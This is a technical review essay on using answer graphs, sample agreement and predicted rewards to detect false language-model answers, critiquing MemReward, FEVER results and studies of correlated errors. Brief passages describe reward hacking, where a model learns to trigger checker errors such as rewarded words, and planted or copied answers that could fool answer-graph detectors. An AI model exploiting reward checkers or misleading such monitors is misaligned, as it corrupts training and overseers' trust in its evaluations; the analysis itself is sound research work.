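The GAT scores above chance but below plain agreement between samples, which needs no labels. It needs less computation per sentence because it draws no extra samples. Its scores cover only the test portion, while the other two rows cover the whole dataset. The random split is a bigger concern here than in the biomedical data. Each biography has about eight sentences, and some biographies probably contain far more errors than others, so information that identifies the person could help the network predict errors.

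FEVER contains 185,445 claims that people wrote by rephrasing and altering facts from Wikipedia. Each claim is labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The GAT labelled 64.7% of the claims correctly without looking anything up. UNC-NLP, the winner of a 2018 competition on this dataset, searched Wikipedia for evidence and got 68.2%.

Nonkes and colleagues also report that the GAT beat UNC-NLP on precision, by 0.471 to 0.423. But *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports the second figure as the precision of the evidence sentences that UNC-NLP retrieved, not of its labels, so the two figures measure different things.

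A classifier that reads only the claim is a better comparison for judging the graph. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), such a BERT classifier got 61.7% right on FEVER's development set, where chance is 33.3%. Many of the labels can evidently be predicted from the wording of the claims. The GAT beats this per-answer classifier by only three points, on a different portion of the data. FEVER's official split separates claims by the Wikipedia page they came from, so shared content should help less than in the biomedical test.

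The GAT's precision and accuracy on FEVER are also hard to reconcile. The official test set has equal numbers of each label. If the precision of 0.471 is an average over the labels, as elsewhere in the paper, the network could reach 64.7% accuracy on that set only by correctly labelling nearly all the claims in two classes and almost none in the third. The test data may have been unbalanced. In FEVER's training data, 55% of the claims are "supported", so giving every claim that label would score 55% on data with the same mix.

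### Do false answers cluster?

Later studies support a narrower claim than Nonkes and colleagues make. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) drew 150 answers to each of 200 prompts from ten open models and kept only prompts with enough correct and incorrect answers to compare. Correct answers to the same prompt lay closer together than false ones. With 30 to 50 labelled answers to a prompt, they could classify the rest with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 90%.

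This supports methods based on agreement, but not the assumption of homophily. The labels spread only among answers to one prompt, and the false answers were the less cohesive group.

False answers to one medical question can form several clusters. *MedHallu* (2025) generated 50 false answers per question and grouped them by mutual entailment. Answers in the same group tended either all to fool the language models used as detectors or all to be caught. The groups that fooled the detectors were closer to the true answer than the groups that were caught.

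Evidence for a cluster that spans questions is weaker. *A novel hallucination classification framework* (Zavhorodnii, Dehtiarov and Konovalenko, 2025) had small models write correct and fabricated answers to questions from Natural Questions, then compressed the answers' embeddings to a few dimensions. For Llama 3.1, the centre of the fabricated answers was about 5.9 units from the centre of the reference answers, compared with 2.9 for the correct ones. But these models also fabricated answers on request, from different prompts than the correct answers, so the separation could reflect the prompts. *Hallucination Detection* (Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro, 2025) also found statistically significant differences between the embedding distances of correct and hallucinated answers, but its detector was right only 66% of the time.

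Marín gives a reason to doubt that embeddings help much in detecting an error that leaves the rest of the answer intact. Embedding models learn to place texts with similar words and topics close together, whether or not the texts are true. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, the answers "Sydney" and "Canberra" get similar embeddings. Marín calls this a working hypothesis because nobody has proved it for embedding models in general. Contrastive training on truth labels could in principle bring out a difference between true and false answers, but only if the original embeddings contain one.

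*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested a related idea, that false answers lie further from their source documents. When Sinha made false answers by swapping answers between questions, a combination of embedding similarity, entailment and word matching separated them perfectly from the correct ones. On HaluEval, catching about 95% of the false answers meant flagging every correct answer as well. But Marín separated HaluEval's answers with an AUROC of 0.941 by comparing them with the question instead of the document, so how easily the same false answers can be detected can depend on what their embeddings are compared with.

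The text contained the information needed to judge HaluEval's answers. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, caught 67% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct ones. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based method would have wrongly flagged about 78% of the correct answers at the same detection rate.

### Adding new statements

Nonkes and colleagues name several limits of their method. Someone has to design the labels and the graph for each dataset, and the network's predictions come without explanations. They also consider the method hard to scale, because each new statement must be compared with those already in the graph. The number of comparisons grows quadratically, not exponentially as they write. 22,000 statements make 242 million pairs, and all of FEVER's claims would make about 17 billion.

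They add that GATs have trouble with new nodes, which rules out real-time classification, and suggest networks designed for changing graphs. This seems too pessimistic for single statements, because the trained weights apply to any node and label recovery already attaches new statements without retraining. With one layer, judging a new statement takes 22,000 similarity calculations and about 2,400 messages, which is little work for a modern computer. A statement on an unfamiliar subject is harder to judge, because its neighbours can help only if falsehoods resemble each other across subjects.

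## A memory of past questions: predicting whether new answers are correct

Luo, Feng and colleagues released *MemReward* in 2026 and use it to train language models when only 20% of the training questions have a known answer. Its graph covers many questions at once, like Nonkes and colleagues' graph of statements, but its similarity edges join questions instead of answers.

In reinforcement learning from answer rewards, a model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a reward, usually 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then makes answers with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

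The version that Luo and colleagues use, GRPO, compares eight answers to the same question. It subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets 1.29 and each incorrect one gets −0.77. If all eight have the same reward, every value is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A reward predictor for GRPO therefore has to distinguish between answers to the same question, because a prediction based only on the question's difficulty would be the same for all eight.

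### A graph of questions, reasoning and answers

The training set has 5,546 questions from ten benchmarks in mathematics, question answering and programming. Luo and colleagues kept the labels for 1,108 of them. Before training starts, the language model answers each labelled question eight times. Each question becomes a node, and each attempt becomes two more nodes, one for the reasoning and one for the final answer. A small sentence-embedding model turns the text of every node into 384 numbers.

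Similarity edges join each question to the seven questions with the most similar embeddings. Structural edges join a question to the reasoning in each attempt, and the reasoning to the answer it led to. No edge joins two attempts directly.

The graph network has two GATv2 layers, with separate learned weights for each type of edge. For a question node $q$, one layer computes

$$h_q' = \varphi\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\sum_{p}\alpha_{qp}\,\Theta_1 h_p + \sum_{t}\alpha_{qt}\,\Theta_2 h_t\Bigr]\Bigr),$$

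where $p$ runs over the similar questions and $t$ over the reasoning nodes of the question's own attempts. The attention weights add up to 1 within each type of edge, so the similar questions and the attempts have the same total weight.

After the second layer, the network scores an attempt by comparing its reasoning and answer nodes with the question node:

$$r = \frac{M_1 h_q \cdot M_2\,(h_t \,\|\, h_a)}{\sqrt{d}} + b.$$

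$M_1$ and $M_2$ are learned matrices that produce lists of length $d$, and $b$ is a learned constant. The paper reports scores between 0 and 1, so the network presumably applies a sigmoid to its output. An answer that scores above 0.5 gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0. Training this network took 173 seconds.

### From an old label to a new answer

When an unlabelled question appears during training, the system connects it and its eight attempts to the graph through edges to the seven most similar labelled questions. The nodes for those labelled questions contain only text embeddings, not labels, so a label can affect a new score only through the weights the network learned from it.

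Suppose the new question asks the model to expand (2x + 3)(x + 5), and one of its neighbours is an old question about a similar product. During training, a "correct" label on an old attempt pushed the graph network's weights towards values that give such attempts high scores. The first layer passes the reasoning from the old attempts to the old question's node. The second passes information from that node to the new question's node, and the formula above then compares the result with each new attempt. The old reasoning can therefore raise or lower the new scores, if training has produced weights that distinguish good reasoning from bad. The text of the old answer cannot reach the new question's node, because it is three steps away and the network has only two layers.

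New attempts at the same question also affect one another. Each answer's embedding passes to its reasoning node in the first layer and to the question node in the second. The question node then contains a weighted average of all eight answers, which the formula multiplies by the numbers for each attempt. The product resembles the degree score, an answer's mean similarity to the others. The network could therefore learn to score an answer higher when it agrees with the others, even though its inputs include no agreement features.

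### How accurate the predictions are

Luo and colleagues compare the graph network with a vote among the seven nearest neighbours and with an ordinary neural network without a graph. The table gives the share of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the test questions that each method classified correctly.

| Method | All (%) | Mathematics (%) | Question answering (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a graph | 73.5 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 64.8 |
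| Nearest-neighbour vote | 77.5 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 68.3 |
| Graph network | 83.8 | 87.1 | 82.2 | 73.1 |

These figures look less impressive when compared with simply labelling every answer wrong. On the validation questions, the graph network had an accuracy of 86.1%, a precision of 0.717 and a recall of 0.704, which together imply that only about 24% of the answers were correct. If the test answers had a similar mix, labelling them all wrong would be about 76% accurate, which is better than the network without a graph and nearly as good as the nearest-neighbour vote.

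The graph network's AUROC of 0.917 on the validation questions shows that it learns something useful. But part of that score could come from recognising easy questions, which doesn't help GRPO. An AUROC computed within each question, like the one Sharma and colleagues report, would measure what matters for GRPO.

The network without a graph is a weak baseline because its only input is the question's embedding, so it has to give all eight answers the same score. Beating it shows that the attempts contain useful information, but doesn't show whether the edges add any. A matched per-answer classifier would also take the reasoning and the answer as input. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) describes a verifier of this kind, trained on a small labelled set. The accuracy comparison in *MemReward* includes neither such a classifier nor vote share.

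One of the paper's examples shows why vote share matters. The question asks how many days 12 pints of juice will last if Erin drinks 3 cups a day. The model had answered the seven neighbouring questions correctly in only 19 of 56 attempts, which suggested that its new answers were probably wrong. The graph network still scored the five correct answers between 0.58 and 0.77 and the three incorrect ones below 0.05. But this was a multiple-choice question, so the five correct answers all gave the same letter, and a majority vote would have separated them from the incorrect ones equally well.

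A test of transfer between subjects also suggests that the memory of similar questions contributes little. Luo and colleagues trained a graph network only on the question-answering benchmarks, with no labels from any mathematics problem, and it classified 84.4% of mathematics answers correctly, compared with 87.1% for the network trained on all subjects. When they trained on mathematics and tested on question answering, the accuracy was 82.5%. Most of what the network learned must therefore apply across subjects, such as how the reasoning fits the question or how far the attempts agree.

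The same test includes a baseline that may be a closer match to the graph network. The paper describes it as a network with "the same input features" but no graph, and it scored 71.4% on mathematics and 75.1% on question answering. If those features include the reasoning and the answer, this comparison is the paper's best evidence for message passing. However, both scores are again slightly below what labelling every answer wrong would probably achieve, so the baseline may just have trained badly.

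### Training a language model on predicted rewards

In the main experiment, labelled questions keep their true rewards and the graph network predicts the rewards for the others. The table compares training on this combination with training on the labelled questions alone and with training on all the labels. The scores are averages over the test questions from all ten benchmarks.

| Language model | Labelled 20% only (%) | With predicted rewards (%) | All labels (%) | Share of the gap closed |
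|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.7 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6 | 77.6 | 79.4 | 63% |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that their method reaches 97.3% of the full-label score on Qwen2.5-3B. The labelled questions alone already reach 95.6% of it.

The gain of 1.35 points on that model is small but probably real. Of the 3,329 test questions, 246 were answered correctly only with predicted rewards and 201 only without them, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 2.6 points for the gain. The difference was also significant in a paired test over six training runs (p < 0.05). The gain comes mainly from mathematics, where the score rose by 2.7 points. The score rose by 0.5 points in question answering and fell by 1.7 in programming. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose by 11.0 points in mathematics,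 1.6 in question answering and 1.7 in programming.

The smaller model scored slightly higher in mathematics with predicted rewards than with all the labels (72.5% against 71.6%). Luo and colleagues suspect that the noisier rewards in the other two subjects gave mathematics more influence on the training. To check, they raised the share of true labels in question answering and programming to 70%. Both subjects improved, and mathematics fell to 70.4%.

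Every method also used labels beyond the 20%, in a validation set of 2,217 questions for choosing the best version of the model. That is twice as many questions as in the labelled part of the training set. Someone with so few labels would probably want to train on some of these too, which would raise the score of the simplest baseline.

### Fixed propagation and learned messages

Label propagation, an older method, repeatedly replaces each unlabelled node's value with an average of its neighbours' values, using fixed weights, so it involves no training. Luo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-3B scored 75.97% with rewards from label propagation, 0.30 points higher than with the labelled questions alone. Learned message passing added 1.35 points.

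Comparing the learned network with label propagation is a fair test of whether the learned weights help, but label propagation is at a severe disadvantage if it runs on the same graph. The eight new attempts occupy identical positions in that graph, so propagation from old questions gives them all the same value, leaving no differences for GRPO to compare. The learned network can distinguish the attempts because it also uses the embeddings of their text. A classifier that used those embeddings without any edges could distinguish them too.

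Another baseline kept the 30% of unlabelled answers to which the language model gave the highest probability and assigned them rewards on that basis. It scored 72.55%, about three points lower than ignoring the unlabelled questions did.

Luo and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their method. On Qwen2.5-3B, treating all edges as one type lowered the mathematics score from 80.1% to 76.4%. Removing the reasoning nodes lowered mathematics to 77.6% and programming from 63.0% to 58.0%. Replacing the graph network with the one that reads only the question lowered question answering from 75.6% to 72.0%.

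The last result is puzzling. A network that reads only the question gives all eight answers the same reward, so the unlabelled questions should have had almost no effect, leaving the score close to the 75.1% from the labelled questions alone. Either the network received more than the question, or something other than reward quality can change the score by about three points.

### Coin tosses work almost as well

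The paper's noise test is the strongest reason to doubt that training scores measure prediction quality. Luo and colleagues flipped a random share of the predicted rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B, turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and left the true rewards unchanged.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and give a simple way to interpret such a test. With random errors, the learning signal is proportional to

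$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-},$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of incorrect answers that get a reward and $\rho^{-}$ is the share of correct answers that don't. Flipping a fraction $f$ of the rewards multiplies $J$ by $1 - 2f$.

| Predicted rewards flipped | Signal left, relative to no flips | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 68.1 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 67.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 67.1 |
| 70% | −0.4 | 58.1 |
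| 90% | −0.8 | 47.1 |

At 50%, each predicted reward is as likely to be wrong as right. The model's score fell by only 1.0 point and was still 4.4 points higher than with the labelled questions alone, so about four fifths of the apparent benefit of the predicted rewards on this model remains when they contain no information about which answers are right. The rewards do affect the model, since its performance is much worse when most of them are wrong.

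Luo and colleagues credit the true rewards on labelled questions and GRPO's comparison of eight answers. They say the comparison limits the effect of isolated mistakes as long as the predictions stay informative. But predictions flipped half the time are not informative.

A possible explanation is that the baseline trains badly. All methods are set to train for 410 steps with 128 questions each. If the baseline ran for all 410 steps, it saw each of its 1,108 questions about 47 times, whereas a model that also had the unlabelled questions saw each one nine or ten times. The baseline may have overfitted, although choosing the best version on the validation set should have limited this. A better baseline for all four language models would train for fewer steps or add the unlabelled questions with random rewards.

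Random rewards alone can also improve some models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the model had seen the test problems before. This effect is less likely to explain the results of Luo and colleagues, because they start from instruction-tuned models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found only marginal gains from random rewards for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It also found that random rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B or harmed it. With that model, predicted rewards did 3.0 points better than using the labelled questions alone.

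### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Random errors are relatively mild because a model cannot learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors a model can learn to trigger do much more harm. In one controlled arithmetic experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the rewards were correct. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise test covers only random errors.

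A graph network that stays fixed while the language model changes could have weaknesses of this kind. Luo and colleagues measured the graph network's accuracy at three stages of training Qwen2.5-3B and found 74.9%, 76.1% and 77.3%, which they take as evidence that it remains reliable. But by the end of training, the language model was answering about 77% of the test questions correctly. If it did about as well on the training questions, labelling every answer correct would have been as accurate as using the graph network. The AUROC within questions at each stage would show whether the network still separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

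### Votes as rewards

*MemReward* also doesn't compare its method with the simplest way to reward answers to unlabelled questions, which is to reward every answer that matches the majority. These rewards can be accurate even when the majority is usually wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. When wrong answers are scattered, few match the wrong majority, so most correctly get a reward of 0.

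Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, combine majority votes with a small set of labelled questions. They argue against linking questions through embeddings of their answers, because what counts as a correct answer differs between questions. Instead, their method tracks how the share of answers matching the majority changes during training for each unlabelled question. It uses the question only if this curve resembles the average curve for labelled questions, which shows the share of correct answers.

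With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled mathematics questions, this method reached an average accuracy of 42.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, 3.2 points more than training on the labelled questions alone. Adding the unlabelled questions without selecting among them, with rewards based on the model's confidence, gained only 0.6 points. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which may have already seen some of the test problems. Yang and colleagues' objection does not apply directly to the edges in *MemReward*, because they rely on similarity between questions, not between answers. But Yang and colleagues' method shows that labelled and unlabelled questions can be connected without a graph.

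Rewarding answers by majority vote makes the majority answer more common with each round of training, whether or not it is right, a problem that a fixed graph network avoids. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the accuracy of vote-based rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising.

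## When several answers share the same mistake

If a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers all agree, so vote-based rewards can rise while accuracy falls. A trained graph network has the same weakness if its input records only how much the answers agree. When a correct consensus and a wrong one produce the same graph, the network must give both the same score.

### The best score that agreement allows

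Li and colleagues' training loss is lowest when the network outputs $p(y_i \mid G)$, the probability that answer $i$ is correct given the graph $G$. If 100 questions produce identical graphs and the consensus is right on 80 of them, the best output for the consensus answer is 0.8 on all 100. That score is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC on those questions is 0.5.

Suppose three models answer questions that have two possible answers, and each model is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability 0.343/0.370, or 93%. If two of the models copy the third, the panel is always unanimous but is right only 70% of the time, and its graph is the same triangle of matching answers that three independent models produce when they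 agree.

A network trained on labelled questions from either panel would learn how often that panel's triangles are correct, but not which ones are wrong. If it were trained on the independent panel, it would also give the copying panel's answers 93%, which is too high. If half the training questions came from each panel, the best score it could give every triangle would be 76%, which is too low for the independent panel and too high for the copying one.

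Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, prove a version of this limit for two models that judge pairs of opposite claims. Swapping which claim is true turns agreement on the truth into a shared error without changing the models' verdicts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes that when a panel of judges gives numerical scores, an error common to all the judges cannot be identified from the scores without an outside reference or further assumptions.

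The limit applies only to graphs that match. If correct answers tend to lie closer together than false ones, as Ricco, Onofri and colleagues found for answers to the same prompt, the edge weights contain information that a network can learn to use. Short answers provide little of this information. Li and colleagues state that their method does not address consistent mistakes in a model's training data.

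### One model repeating itself

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model makes every time. For each wrong answer that a model gave when always picking the most likely token, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.88 when the wrong answers varied between samples, but only 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The 0.46 follows largely from the definition of a self-consistent error, which requires all of its samples to agree. Some correct answers vary between samples, so the correct answers look slightly less certain than the errors.

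In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The errors that remain in a better model may therefore be the hardest to detect by checking whether its answers agree.

Agents that act in several steps can also repeat their mistakes. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each task ten times and merged the runs into one graph, with situations as nodes and actions as edges. At each node they measured how often two runs took the same action. In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 matched, a consistency of 0.44. The task's score is a weighted average of the consistency at each node and requires no training.

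Across three language models and three sets of tasks, this score predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.811. The best rival measure of consistency reached 0.729, and the agents' stated confidence reached 0.769. The score did worst on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.72. Agents failed some tasks there in all ten runs, but those runs were highly consistent. Ma and colleagues suggest that even failed runs look alike because shopping follows a fixed routine of searching, choosing a product, selecting options and buying.

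One paper describes repeated wrong decisions as an inherent limitation of consistency-based methods, and its formula shows why. If an agent takes one action 90% of the time and another 10%, the expected consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, whichever action is right.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several models helps if their mistakes differ. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is encouraging, but the test is strict because it counts only errors that Llama also repeats in every sample.

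In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one from Hugging Face with 349 models and Stanford's Helm with 71. Their baseline assumes that models choose among the wrong options at random. This understates how often independent models would agree, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

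Ding used a stricter baseline that preserves how often each model picks each option when it is wrong. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with each of three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, and both models in a pair were wrong on only 12 to 15 of them.

| Models compared | Same wrong answer when both wrong (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on the Hugging Face leaderboard | 42 | 13 |
| Pairs on Helm | 60 | 33 |
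| gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 31 |
| gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71 | 38 |
| gpt-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50 | 27 |

The difference for Opus was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on a benchmark of Colombian law. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

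These figures don't measure how often models fail on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

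All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong label. If each model had chosen between the two wrong labels at random, they would all have agreed on only about 0.4% of these pairs. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent models. However, the label counted as correct was the majority choice of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

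Outside multiple-choice questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, on a measure it calls fidelity deviation, though several other models correlated at about 0.90.

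### Stronger models and related models

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more on their errors, even when they come from different companies. On Helm, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate of matching errors was about 13 points higher. Sharing a company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared company (7) or a shared architecture (8).

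Wrong answer keys could explain some of the link between accuracy and shared errors. If a key is wrong, models that answer correctly appear to share an error, and such questions make up more of a model's apparent errors when it makes few real ones. Ding mentions a GPQA question that all four models answered with D, although the listed answer is B.

The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family share more errors than models from different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mix of benchmarks, but 0.40 and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect in rough numerical estimates, where the errors of different models correlated at 0.59.

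Even a real drop in correlation may do little good. For two models with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on false claims and an error correlation of $\rho$, Gorbett and colleagues write the rate at which both accept a false claim as

$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces the rate of shared errors to 6.8%. In tests of 15 open models, pairing models from different families also lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

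### Information that could separate the cases

If the nodes include the models' identities, a network can learn that agreement between two particular models is weak evidence that their answer is right. It could then score the copying panel at 70% and the independent one at 93%. It still couldn't identify which of a panel's unanimous answers are wrong. A new model also has no history for the network to use, and the model's family is a poor substitute for that history.

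Records of which questions models get wrong together measure dependence more directly. Shared wrong answers are better evidence of copying than shared right ones, since correct answers match even without copying. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2013) addresses a similar problem in databases and describes a way to find true values among many sources when some may be copies. For language models, records of shared errors require graded answers from every new model, and a pattern found on trivia questions may not hold for legal ones.

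Pairwise data can also fail to show how often a whole panel of models is wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of them appear independent, but all three fail together on a quarter of the questions instead of an eighth. Correlations on a graph's edges, such as those CAGE-CAL uses, cannot show this difference. All 67 models in Chen's test failed on 5.2% of MATH-500 problems, more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations.

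The format of the questions matters too. None of 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions defeated all of the 52 models that Chen tested on them. When 79 GPQA questions were open-ended, every model failed on ten. Lucky guesses probably hide some joint failures in multiple-choice tests, so a record from such a test may not apply to free text. (A joint failure is less dangerous for agreement-based methods if the wrong answers differ.)

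Evidence from outside the answers can reveal a shared mistake even when all the answers agree. For example, we can run a program against tests or compare a factual claim with a source. These checks don't depend on which model wrote the answer, so they transfer well to new models, but each subject needs its own tests or sources.

Asking a further question can reveal shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask models to judge both "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. It also needs pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, and these are hard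 to write for many subjects.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that asks people to answer a question and predict how others will answer, then selects the answer that is more popular than predicted. If 40% of people say Australia's capital is Canberra, but the average prediction was that 22% would, the method picks Canberra even if the majority says Sydney. It can identify a correct minority answer without labels if people's predictions behave as the method assumes. It can't correct a unanimous mistake, because an answer that nobody gives can't be more popular than predicted.

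A network could also read the answers themselves. Li and colleagues avoid this to improve transfer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the reasoning when errors are correlated, rather than counting matching answers. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations. On self-consistent errors, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.81 when trained and tested on the same dataset and 0.75 when tested on the other dataset. Adding the activations of a second model that read the same answer raised these averages to 0.86 and 0.83.

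The second model needs only the text, so an open model can check answers from a closed one. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone reached 0.874, nearly matching the 0.879 from both models together. A probe on the answering model's own activations must be retrained for each new model.

Transfer to new subjects was worse in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. A classifier trained to find false claims that two models both accepted had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets and 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. Ordinary probes trained to tell true claims from false ones did better on familiar data, at 0.90. Improving these general probes therefore seems more useful for catching shared errors than building a special detector.

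### Planted and copied answers

Anyone who can add several answers to a graph also affects its edges. In the Australian example, three answers name Canberra and two name Sydney. Adding two more Sydney answers makes Sydney the largest cluster and changes the features of the existing answers. With the same similarities of 0.9 and 0.4, the mean similarity falls from 0.65 to 0.57 for a Canberra answer and rises from 0.525 to 0.65 for a Sydney answer.

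If outsiders added answers that share a mistake to the graph, a network trained on panels without such planted answers would treat them as independent support. Limiting each source to one vote helps only if the system can distinguish the sources. When one operator draws all the samples from one model, outsiders cannot add nodes directly, but a misleading document in the prompt could cause the same mistake in every sample.

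GraphACM's experiments include no planted or copied runs. Among the trained graph networks, the closest tests are in CAGE-CAL, whose agents could adopt one another's answers, and *MemReward*, whose noise test flipped rewards at random. Neither tested answers chosen to mislead the network, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested an answer-graph system this way.
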